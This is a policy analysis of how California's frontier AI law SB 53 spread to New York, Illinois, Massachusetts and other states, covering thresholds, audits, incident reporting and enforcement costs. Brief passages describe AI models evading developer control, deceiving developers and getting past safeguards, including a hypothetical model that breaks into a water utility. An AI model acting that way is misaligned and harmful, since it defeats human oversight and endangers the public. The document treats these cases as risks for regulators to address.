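Data centers are easier to lose than headquarters, because a company that hasn't built one yet can choose among many states. It will look mainly for cheap land, tax breaks and plenty of electricity. California was at a disadvantage before SB 53, since its industrial customers pay more than twice the national average for power. Six days before Newsom signed the law, OpenAI and its partners announced new data centers in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio. New York's experience suggests that a disclosure law matters less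 than these factors. In November 2025, five months after the legislature passed the RAISE bill, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers, including sites in New York and Texas.

A new data center would rarely bring a company new duties under the three existing laws, because a developer that can afford one almost certainly sells in the state already. But a state that limited the computing done within its borders would give developers a reason to build elsewhere. California's SB 27 could have this effect if its proposed limits on computing for frontier research applied only to computers in the state.

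States without an AI industry have no headquarters to lose, but they also have less to offer a company choosing where to open an office. A developer in California has access to many experienced researchers and investors, and would be reluctant to leave them. A governor trying to attract a first laboratory to a state without that advantage may reasonably worry about even a small legal cost, or about appearing unfriendly.

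A small state also has less power to keep products in its market. Under the assumptions used for New York, a developer would break even by leaving a state that supplied about 0.6 percent of its sales. Vermont produces about 0.15 percent of US economic output. If Vermont copied California's text, developers could reuse the documents they already publish, and leaving would save them almost nothing. If it wrote its own audit or testing rules, some developers might decide to leave.

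The warning is most serious for laws that limit development itself. Writing a safety framework costs a company roughly the same amount whatever its sales, but an order to suspend a model could cost it sales around the world. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual sales, half from one model and a tenth from California. If California made it withdraw that model everywhere for three months, the developer would lose $2.5 billion in sales. Leaving California would cost it $2 billion a year. If leaving let it escape the order, it might be better off leaving, at least for that year.

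AB 1 would allow such orders, so California can't assume that developers would respond to it as they have to SB 53. A company considering leaving would still have to weigh whether the state could enforce an order against it afterward and how many customers it could win back if it returned. California accounts for about a seventh of US economic output and is home to most of the leading developers, so a smaller state that copied AB 1 would be taking a greater risk.

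## How did California's text reach other states?

New York and Illinois are the only states that have enacted a version of California's SB 53. New York's legislature first passed a bill of its own, then replaced most of it with California's wording in March 2026. Illinois used much the same wording in the act its governor signed in July, but added a yearly audit. Legislators in both states acted before anybody could tell whether SB 53 made AI safer. They knew that Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill and signed SB 53, and that some of the largest developers had accepted it.

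### Four ways a policy spreads

Political scientists speak of policy diffusion when one government adopts a policy because another has done so. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested four explanations on the antismoking laws of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000:

- Learning: a government copies a policy that seems to have succeeded elsewhere, either in its effects or in its politics.
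- Competition: a government considers what its neighbors' choices do to its own economy. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town, but it may gladly match its neighbors where uniformity helps business.
- Imitation: a government copies another because it wants to resemble it, without studying the policy much.
- Pressure, which Shipan and Volden call coercion: a higher level of government uses money or its own laws to push a lower one toward a policy or away from it.

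They found evidence for all four. Imitation had the shortest-lived effect. Larger cities relied less on imitation, were better at learning from others, and were less afraid of losing business.

The reason for copying matters because a government that learns tends to adopt policies that work, while one that imitates may adopt a policy that doesn't suit it. But two states can also have similar laws without either copying the other, for instance because the same company lobbied both. Gilardi (2016) therefore distinguishes convergence, in which policies become more alike, from the process of diffusion.

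### What California dropped

SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have required much more than disclosure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut that customer off. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

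Under the bill, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of the model's training cost.

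Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, kept the earlier bill's safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He left out the shutdown requirement, the requirements for computing providers and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and found no such requirement in the newer state bills it compared in mid-2026.

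SB 53 also lost provisions in the legislature, the best known being an audit clause that a committee added in July 2025. According to CSIS, an earlier version also required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature could then have decided whether to cover them. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that small, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. The reporting clause would have partly addressed that gap, which remains in the law he signed.

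| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (final text 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Only in the June 2025 bill | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Only in a draft | Only in a draft | Yes |
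| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Only in a draft | Yes |

### New York replaces its own bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE bill on 12 June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. The two bills had a similar purpose but different wording. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists several duties that only New York's bill contained. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, and to send its safety plan to the Attorney General as well as publish it. But unlike California's bill, New York's did not require a separate transparency report for each model.

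The rewrite Hochul demanded in return for her signature was made through a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes a law the governor has just approved. New York governors often use these amendments to get changes without a veto. The legislature introduced this one in January 2026, and Hochul signed it in March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call it a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect" in *The new frontier*. The phrase plays on "California effect", an older name for the way California's strict car-emission rules spread.

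The definition of the harm that the laws aim to prevent shows how much New York changed.

| Part of the definition | California's SB 53 | New York's bill of June 2025 | Final laws of New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
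| Weapons of mass destruction | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one | Creating or using one | Same as California |
| A model acting without human oversight | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a person | What would be a crime by a person | Same as California |
| Loss of control | Evading the control of its developer or user | Not included | Same as California |

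New York and Illinois also copied California's exclusions, including the unusual one about share prices. The two states' drafters are unlikely to have come up with all of these provisions independently.

Matching words don't always show that one state copied another. Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a 2026 proposal, defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy". Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) has the same phrase, except that "its" becomes "the system's", but that bill is three months older than SB 53 as signed. SB 1047 had used the phrase in 2024. California's legislators also copied some of their text from federal documents. Part of the phrase goes back to a 2023 risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the threshold of 10^26 operations came from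 an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023.

### Illinois puts the audit back

The Illinois bill draws on California's law for whistleblower protection and on New York's for deadlines, registration and penalties. It also restores the yearly audit that both states had dropped. Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, reported that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously on 27 May 2026, even with the audit requirement.

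Illinois legislators had another model in *HB4705*, which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a single plan covering both public safety and child protection. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026 and has not advanced since.

### Massachusetts copies the text, then goes further

In early 2025, Senator Barry Finegold of Massachusetts introduced S. 37, which would have required safety protocols under the Attorney General's oversight. A committee then redrafted it as *Senate, No. 2630* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). The redraft has a filing date of 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53. It has the same title as California's act, adopts its thresholds for computing power, revenue and casualties, and leaves outside audits optional.

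Some of the copied provisions have little to do with safety. SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Agency Checklists reported that S. 2630 would create MassCompute, modeled on a California program. This looks like imitation in Shipan and Volden's sense, although a state that wants an AI industry could have its own reasons to create such a program.

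In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate went further than California when it added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill. Outside evaluators would assess the catastrophic risks of the leading developers' models at least once every 120 days and, unlike the Illinois auditor, would judge the danger themselves. The results would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a model's development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

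The proposal has split the companies that supported the Illinois act. Anthropic calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wants Massachusetts to follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also argues that the reviews would delay models that defend against cyberattacks. That is a real drawback if developers have to wait for a review before releasing a model. Reviews scheduled by calendar date need not require this, so whether releases are delayed depends largely on the final wording.

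The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google on OpenAI's side. Beale's (2026) *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* found that Anthropic's employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while lawmakers were considering the rules. This shows that Anthropic's staff are interested in the state's politics, but not that the donations changed any legislator's vote.

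The rules may still fail. The House passed its version of the economic development bill 148–2 on 8 July with no frontier AI provisions. Six negotiators, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. Mendelsohn (*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026) reports that they still had no agreement on 3 December and that the bill fails if both chambers don't pass a final version by 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey left AI safeguards out of her original proposal. She is also trying to attract AI companies and keep start-ups from leaving, so competition with other states may be making the Senate's text less likely to pass.

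### Michigan and Utah

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's HB 4668 in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished, and it is closer to the stricter bills of that period. A developer would have to publish a safety plan, protect whistleblowers and hire outside auditors. According to CSIS, the bill would cover a developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models in the past year, and any of its models that cost more than $5 million. The low $5 million threshold was apparently meant to catch cheap but capable models like R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

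Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) was already pessimistic about the bill a few weeks after its introduction. A House committee reported the bill in September 2025, but LegiList's *HB 4668* lists no action since its referral to another committee on 19 March 2026. The bill will lapse when the two-year session ends this month. The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* argued that Lightner's bills would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. That prediction makes little sense for a company that would keep selling in Michigan.

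In Utah, the pressure came from the White House. Representative Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, proposed HB 286, which would require frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and summaries of their risk assessments. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without naming a provision it objects to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the memo as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in state legislatures.

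The bill returned to the House Rules Committee on 3 March, according to the Better Utah Institute, and the session ended that week without Senate action. Utah legislators were willing to regulate AI in other ways, since Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing. The memo therefore probably mattered, though HB 286 might have failed anyway.

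So far, all three states with frontier AI laws have had Democratic governors and legislatures, and all are among the six most populous states. Shipan and Volden found that imitation was mainly small cities copying larger neighbors, but no small state has yet copied California's law. Three cases are too few to say whether party, size or federal pressure matters most.

### Why the laws became so similar

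Legislators in New York and Illinois could learn more from SB 53's politics than from its effects. California had shown which duties a governor worried about his state's AI industry would accept, and which ones had contributed to a veto. Legislators had little time to see how the law worked in practice, because Hochul agreed to the rewrite before SB 53 took effect and the Illinois House voted less than five months after it did. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts moving quickly toward it once it was law.

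California's text has constrained later bills less than the term "lock-in" suggests. Illinois added the audit requirement, the Massachusetts Senate voted for independent evaluations, and California legislators have introduced AB 1 to replace much of SB 53. California's definitions have spread with few changes, but legislators have again begun to expand the duties attached to them.

CSIS also points to overlap among the people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a group drafting Europe's code for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California Report and part of that code. Lawmakers in different states coordinated their bills, and the same advocacy groups, some with the same funders, worked on several of them. Since only a few companies build frontier models, legislators everywhere heard from the same ones.

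This explains why the bills looked alike even before SB 53 became law, when the Carnegie Endowment found important overlaps between the California, New York and Michigan bills in July 2025. But this doesn't explain why New York replaced its own definitions with California's. The simpler explanation for that change is that the governor wanted it and could have vetoed the bill. In Gilardi's terms, the shared structure looks largely like convergence, and the shared wording is diffusion.

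Anthropic's influence is harder to measure. In July 2025 it published a transparency framework for state, federal and international legislators. The framework would have required only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, much as SB 53 does. Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 the same week. But New York had already passed its bill, and SB 1047 had called for published safety plans in 2024. CSIS also notes that Anthropic's proposal, unlike the state bills, had no measures to secure a model's weights. Anthropic probably helped make a disclosure law acceptable, but it did not originate the idea or supply the whole text.

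### Is there now a national standard?

Law firms disagree about how to describe the result. Levi and colleagues say the Illinois act adds to an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), also calls them "essentially a national framework". The argument for a national standard is that a developer selling nationwide will follow the strictest rule that applies to it anywhere.

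This is convincing for anything a company posts on its website. It is also plausible for internal procedures, since a company that has to report to New York within 72 hours needs staff who can recognize an incident that quickly. But other duties don't extend to other states. Ohio's officials have no right to receive the incident reports, and Ohio's Attorney General can't sue a developer for violating its own framework.

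The national standard therefore makes copying easier, because a developer has little reason to fight a bill that requires a document it already publishes. It also makes copying less necessary, because a legislature gains little by requiring that document again. A state that copies the text mainly gets the power to enforce the requirement itself and information for its own officials.

Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that the shared template may suit the largest developers but "should worry everyone else", because start-ups build their products on those developers' models. SB 53 imposes no duties on these start-ups, so it could affect them only through the price or availability of the models. Engine's concern would be more serious if states began to restrict model releases.

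### Contagion or learning?

R Street describes the spread of state AI laws as "policy contagion", in which legislators alarmed about AI copy one another's mistakes and then suffer "buyer's remorse". One of its examples is New York following California on frontier AI. It also says that some states pair frontier rules with child safety rules to get around President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Utah's bill and the failed Illinois HB4705 both combined the two, but R Street doesn't show that this was the sponsors' motive. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* more mildly calls the 2026 bills "a Sacramento effect with local flavor".

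R Street is right that the frontier laws spread before there was evidence that they worked. But its examples of regret involve other AI laws, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and a California law on labeling AI-generated content. Legislators who now regret SB 53 mostly think it is too weak.

### Three earlier state laws

Data-breach notification is the most encouraging precedent for SB 53's supporters. In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had taken their personal data. Early in 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold records to identity thieves, notified about 35,000 Californians. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified about 110,000 people in other states. Many states soon passed their own laws, and in 2018 Alabama became the last of the 50. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that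 these laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. By then 46 states had such laws, so most had acted without that evidence.

Frontier AI laws may not spread the way breach notification laws did. Breach letters went directly to the people affected, so a Texan could see that Californians had been warned when he had not. A critical safety incident report goes to a state office that keeps it confidential, so voters in other states are unlikely to notice that their own state doesn't require one.

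The first state to pass a law doesn't always provide the model for others. California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and by the end of 2024, 19 states had one. Most of the other 18 followed a 2021 Virginia law, which was based on a bill that had failed in Washington State. Businesses generally preferred Virginia's version because it set up no new agency and gave consumers no right to sue. SB 53 leaves less room for a weaker alternative because it requires little beyond disclosure. A competing model is more likely to be stricter, and Massachusetts could provide one by January.

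Colorado's AI Act drew more imitators than SB 53, but they were less successful. The act was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite publicly warning that it would create a complex compliance regime. MultiState (2025) counted 33 bills similar to Colorado's introduced around the country in 2025, compared with a dozen AI safety bills in nine states. Yet no other state enacted Colorado's model that year, and Virginia's governor vetoed a version of it. Colorado's own legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. CAID, a tracker of state AI legislation, reports that a group convened by the governor proposed replacing the act in early 2026. Newsom, unlike Polis, vetoed the bill he objected to, SB 1047, and later gave other states a milder law to copy.

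## Which provisions can another state copy, and which need something it may lack?

A state can copy SB 53's publishing duties almost word for word, because they need little more than an Attorney General willing to sue. Incident reports, audits and rulemaking also need people with technical knowledge, and few states employ many of them. A small state can partly solve this problem by charging developers a fee and accepting the reports and audits that developers already prepare for larger states.

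### Publishing duties

Developers do nearly all the work of publishing frameworks and transparency reports, and no agency has to approve or even receive these documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two states require as identical, so a developer can post one document for both. It could also use that document in any other state that adopted the same requirement.

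Enforcement requires investigative powers that another state may lack. To show that a company broke its own framework, an Attorney General needs evidence that is mostly inside the company. California's Attorney General can issue investigative subpoenas under a general state statute, and SB 53 has no subpoena clause for another state to copy. Where an Attorney General can issue such subpoenas only in certain kinds of case, such as consumer fraud, the legislature should add a subpoena power to its own act.

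### Incident reports

An agency has to receive an incident report, keep it secret and work out what it means. Receiving it is the easiest of these tasks, because state emergency agencies already have someone on duty day and night and the form requires only four pieces of information.

Keeping reports secret is harder, because a report may explain how a model got past its safeguards. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to restrict internal-use reports to staff who need to know. Three trade groups warned in a letter about the bill that such reporting could make people less safe without "ironclad safeguards" (reproduced in the Assembly floor analysis on GovBuddy). This concern grows as more states copy the law, because a thief needs to break into only one of the agencies that hold a report.

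The agency also needs a legal right to refuse public-records requests for the reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, but that exemption has no effect in other states. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Illinois had to amend its Freedom of Information Act in the same bill. Florida's constitution requires a separate bill and a two-thirds vote in each chamber for a new exemption, so the legislature could pass the reporting duty and then fail to pass the exemption.

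Judging the reports is the hardest job, because somebody has to decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face hack showed how debatable that can be. The Assembly analysis estimated that the emergency office's costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year, plus a significant one-time cost for computer systems. The Senate floor analysis, also on GovBuddy, gives an estimate from California's Department of Justice of eight staff and $2 million a year. The department said it could not do the work without extra money. Its estimate seems to fit an earlier draft that sent the reports to the Attorney General.

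### Whistleblower protection

SB 53's whistleblower section depends on other California laws. Employees it doesn't cover can still use section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers reports of legal violations in any industry. Covered employees can use a hotline that the Attorney General already ran. A state that copied only the new section would protect a few safety specialists but not, for example, a network engineer who notices strange traffic.

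Illinois added whistleblower protection by amending its general Whistleblower Act and letting employees use its Workplace Rights Hotline. A state such as Georgia, whose main whistleblower statute covers public employees, would have to write more of the protection from scratch. The trade groups objected that California's existing law was already robust and that SB 53 rewrote it for one industry. By the same reasoning, a state with weak existing law has a reason to write a fuller section.

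The benefit also depends on where the employees are. In a state with no AI laboratory, the section might protect only a few people who work from home.

### Audits

A legislature can easily copy the Illinois audit clause, but it can't be sure that enough auditors will be available. The clause requires auditors to be competent in frontier model safety and financially independent of the developer, and many people with that competence have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to get a job at one.

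The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warned that New York's original bill could leave developers waiting for scarce auditors. Europe's code for AI developers has an exception for a similar shortage. CSIS notes that it lets a company skip an outside evaluation if it can't find adequate experts. A state could copy this exception, but it should make the company prove that it searched, because otherwise every company will have an excuse to skip the evaluation.

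The number of audits should be manageable if states cooperate. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, so Illinois will need five to eight audits a year. If twenty states each required a separate audit, the same companies would need 100 to 160 a year.

Auditors also need a standard, and a vague framework gives them little to check. Another state would do best to wait for the first Illinois audits in 2028 and accept those reports instead of ordering its own, though it would receive only redacted versions unless its law required more. California's new rules on auditors may produce a list of qualified firms that other states can use.

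### Rulemaking and CalCompute

One sentence in a statute can give an agency the power to write rules, but the agency then needs staff who understand the technology. The power is valuable because statutes leave many details open. Governor Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An agency can supply the missing detail later and change it without a new bill.

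Such staff are hard to recruit because AI companies want them too. Among contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, Michael Chen has since joined California's emergency office, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. New York's solution is to charge developers a fee that funds its office. Such a fee can cover salaries, but it won't persuade a specialist to move to a small state capital.

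The section of SB 53 that creates CalCompute, a public computing cluster, takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The state expected planning alone to cost $2.5 million. New York's comparable project, Empire AI, began with more than $400 million in public and private funds. A state can leave this section out without weakening the safety provisions.

### The thresholds

The two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, are easy to copy but hard to apply and keep current. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models are above the computing threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tracked three, all released in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The true number is almost certainly higher. Anthropic, for example, has no model on that list but told California's legislature that SB 53 would govern its systems.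 Brookings wrongly stated that no current model met the threshold.

The count is uncertain because developers don't disclose the relevant figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Epoch AI looked for large models by checking which companies had enough hardware and which had benchmark scores matching those of models known to be large. A state could use the same methods to decide whom to question, but it would need the company's records to prove that a model had crossed the threshold.

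The number of covered companies is a little clearer. Brookings puts it at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The public registers in New York and Illinois should soon provide better figures for companies, though not for models.

A computing threshold becomes outdated partly because developers keep using more computing, so more of their models cross it. Stanford HAI puts the growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer now training models with 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in just under two years. Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 would grow from about 10 in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

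Developers also find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose these improvements halve the computing needed each year. The law would cover a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today, but a year later another company could train an equally dangerous model with 6 × 10^25 operations and have no duties under the law.

The Carnegie Endowment cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what the threshold misses. DeepSeek's latest models in 2025 were below the threshold, although federal tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as AB 1 proposes, would cover more of these models. CSIS counts about fifteen known models between the two thresholds, so the number of known models covered would rise from three to about eighteen.

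The revenue threshold creates a different gap. The California Report warned against thresholds based on a company's size because small developers can build risky models. The trade groups quoted this warning in opposing SB 53. They had also opposed SB 1047 and were not asking for wider regulation, but the warning is sound. Legislators raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million in September 2025 to answer opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis on GovBuddy. The higher figure was therefore a political compromise, and another state has no technical reason to keep it. One advantage of revenue is that a state can check it against a company's accounts.

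A state can keep its thresholds current in three ways.

| Method | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides | Elected officials make the decision | Usually takes a year or more |
| Agency rules | An early draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer | Can take months instead of years | Needs technical staff and a clear grant of power |
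| Designation of a model | The EU's AI Office can designate a model below its threshold of 10^25 | Catches a single cheap but dangerous model | The agency has to assess the model, and its developer may not know in advance that it will be covered |

SB 53 sets sensible criteria for the Department of Technology's review. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. But even if legislators adopted the department's first recommendations in 2027, the change would normally not take effect until January 2028.

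Agency rules seem the best choice for a large state with technical staff. New York's office has a general rulemaking power, though it probably can't change a number in the statute. A small state could start with California's figures and let its agency adopt California's later changes by rule. Most states would lack the capacity to designate individual models, because someone has to test each model and defend the result in court.

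### Deemed-compliance clauses

SB 53's deemed-compliance clause covers only incident reporting. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer then tells the office that it will follow the federal rule instead. Brookings suggests that EU standards could also qualify, but the text on GovBuddy mentions only federal ones.

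California keeps its power to enforce. A developer that fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53, even if the federal document is only voluntary guidance. The office must also withdraw the designation if the federal standard is no longer equivalent. California may lose information, though, because the federal rule need not require a report to the state. New York avoids this by asking for copies, so its version is the better one for another state to copy.

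None of the three laws recognizes another state's rules, and a fourth state could usefully add a clause that does. Under such a clause, a developer could comply by reporting an incident to New York on time and sending the new state a copy the same day. A similar clause could accept the Illinois audit. The developer would do the work once, and each state could still sue a developer that did it badly.

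Under such a clause, the new state's law would weaken if New York weakened its own. Courts in some states also don't let a legislature adopt another government's future changes automatically. The legislature can deal with both problems by having its own agency designate the other state's rule and withdraw the designation if the rule changes, as California does for federal rules.

### Which differences between states cost money?

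The International Center for Law & Economics describes state AI regulation as a "chaotic patchwork" and warns of "50 competing AI regimes". Most of its examples are laws and bills on uses of AI such as hiring and lending, which define AI differently from state to state. This complaint applies less to frontier laws, because California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions. A company can also obey all three laws, since none requires anything another forbids.

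Differences in deadlines add little burden, because a company can prepare for the shortest one. In *From Transparency to Oversight*, the law firm Kilpatrick expects that companies may design their procedures around New York's 72-hour deadline, and recommends one internal system for both states. Another state could choose any deadline of 72 hours or longer with almost no extra work for companies. But the one-hour deadline that AB 1 would set when lives are at imminent risk would require companies to keep qualified staff on call at all times.

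Differences in definitions matter more. If a new state's definition of an incident includes everything in California's and adds escapes that hurt nobody, a company can use the wider definition everywhere. If the two definitions only partly overlap, its lawyers have to check each event against both.

Audits could become the most expensive difference between state laws. Suppose there are six large developers, twenty states require an annual audit, and each audit costs $2 million. The companies would pay a total of $240 million a year if every state required its own audit, but $12 million if the states accepted one another's audits.

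| Difference between states | Added cost for a developer already covered elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A longer incident deadline | Almost none |
| A deadline shorter than any existing one | Real: faster detection and more staff on call |
| A wider incident definition that includes the existing one | Small: more events to report |
| A definition that only partly overlaps | Real: two legal analyses of each event |
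| A separate registration and fee | Small, but payable in every state |
| A separate audit to a different standard | Large |
| Different agency rules or interpretations | Hard to predict |

The last row applies even if every state passes the same text. New York's office can add reporting duties later, and two Attorneys General may disagree about what a company promised in its framework. Identical laws also multiply the penalties for companies that break them. If twenty states had California's text, a company that broke one promise could owe up to $1 million in each, or $20 million in all.

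A new threshold can bring in companies that no other state covers, and for them the whole cost of compliance is new. A state that wants to avoid the complaint that state laws form a patchwork should therefore be more cautious about changing which companies its law covers than about changing a deadline.

### A small state without an AI laboratory

Suppose a state has one million residents, no AI laboratory, and an Attorney General's office with 40 lawyers, none of whom has worked on AI. The state considers copying SB 53 and sending the incident reports to that office. If it needed the eight staff that California's Department of Justice requested, at $2 million a year, the cost would be $2 per resident, compared with about five cents per resident in California. The workload depends on how many companies build frontier models, not on the state's population.

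But the state could probably manage with fewer people. Six large developers would send 24 summaries of internal-use risks a year. If the state also required reports of escapes that hurt nobody, it might receive 40 a year. If a summary takes two days to review and an incident report takes three, reviewing them all would take 168 working days. One specialist could do that in an ordinary year, though not during a crisis. Virginia expected to need at least three new enforcement officers for a 2025 AI bill, but that bill covered many more companies.

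Developers could pay for this. If the specialist, secure storage and occasional outside advice cost $400,000 a year, each of the six developers would owe about $67,000. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is about 0.013 percent.

One specialist is not enough for a lawsuit against a company with hundreds of lawyers, but the state could join a larger state's suit. Attorneys general often sue together, and 46 states signed the 1998 tobacco settlement. A small office could contribute one or two lawyers and rely on California or New York for the technical experts. It would have trouble bringing a case that no large state supported.

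This state should copy the publishing duties, the ban on false statements and the penalties. It should require developers to send it copies of the incident reports they file with New York, and it could accept the Illinois audit once it exists. It has no reason to order its own audits or plan a computing cluster. If it can't hire even one specialist, it should leave out the internal-use summaries, because nobody would read these sensitive documents and they could be stolen.

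### What would a fourth identical law add?

Dougherty describes the Illinois act as part of a state-led push for a national framework. But because the frameworks are already public, a fourth law would have only three practical benefits for residents of the state that passes it.

The clearest gain from copying California's law is in enforcement. The new state's Attorney General could sue a company for violating its own safety framework even if California's was too busy, too cautious or too friendly with the industry to do so. This gain is limited because all states already have laws against deceptive business practices, which an Attorney General might use against a company that publishes a false safety promise. A frontier law would mainly make the case easier, since the state wouldn't have to show that the promise misled consumers.

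With its own law, a small state would also hear about incidents directly. Suppose a model deceives its developer and breaks into the computers of a water utility there, and the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer reports it to California, New York and Illinois. California's officials may pass the report to their own legislature and governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". According to Morrison Foerster, New York's office may share reports with other governmental entities at its discretion. Neither has to tell the small state, even though the utility is there. If the small state had its own law, it would learn of the incident as soon as the others did. An information-sharing agreement with New York might provide much of this benefit, but the small state would then depend on New York's goodwill.

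Finally, another state's copy of SB 53 would be a backup if California repealed the law or stopped enforcing it. It would help much less against a federal statute or a constitutional ruling, which could invalidate all the identical laws at once. New York's and Illinois's laws will also provide some of this backup from January 2027, so each further copy adds less.

The added cost is also small. If each developer spent 200 hours a year on the fourth law at $200 an hour and paid the $67,000 fee, it would spend about $107,000 a year, or roughly $640,000 across six developers. Direct notice of one serious incident could easily be worth more than that to a state, but only if somebody there can read the report and act on it.

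A fourth identical law is therefore worth passing if the state intends to assign people to read the reports and investigate violations. A legislature that copies the text without doing so gains very little, and would get more from the same effort by widening the definition of an incident.

The ratings below assume that the copying state has ordinary legal staff but no AI specialists.

| Provision | Rating | Reason |
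|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Easy | Developers already publish one for California |
| Transparency report | Easy | Developers can reuse the same document |
| Ban on false statements | Easy | Resembles existing laws against deception |
| Registration and fee | Easy | Needs a form and a list, and the fee can pay for other duties |
| Computing and revenue thresholds | Easy | The state can copy two numbers, though it can't easily verify the computing figure |
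| Updating the thresholds | Conditional | Needs regular legislation or an agency with technical staff |
| Civil penalties | Conditional | The Attorney General needs subpoena power and money to sue |
| Incident reporting | Conditional | Needs secure storage, a public-records exemption and someone who can judge the reports |
| Internal-use summaries | Conditional | Useful only if a specialist reads them |
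| Whistleblower protection | Conditional | Depends on existing labor law and on employees who work in the state |
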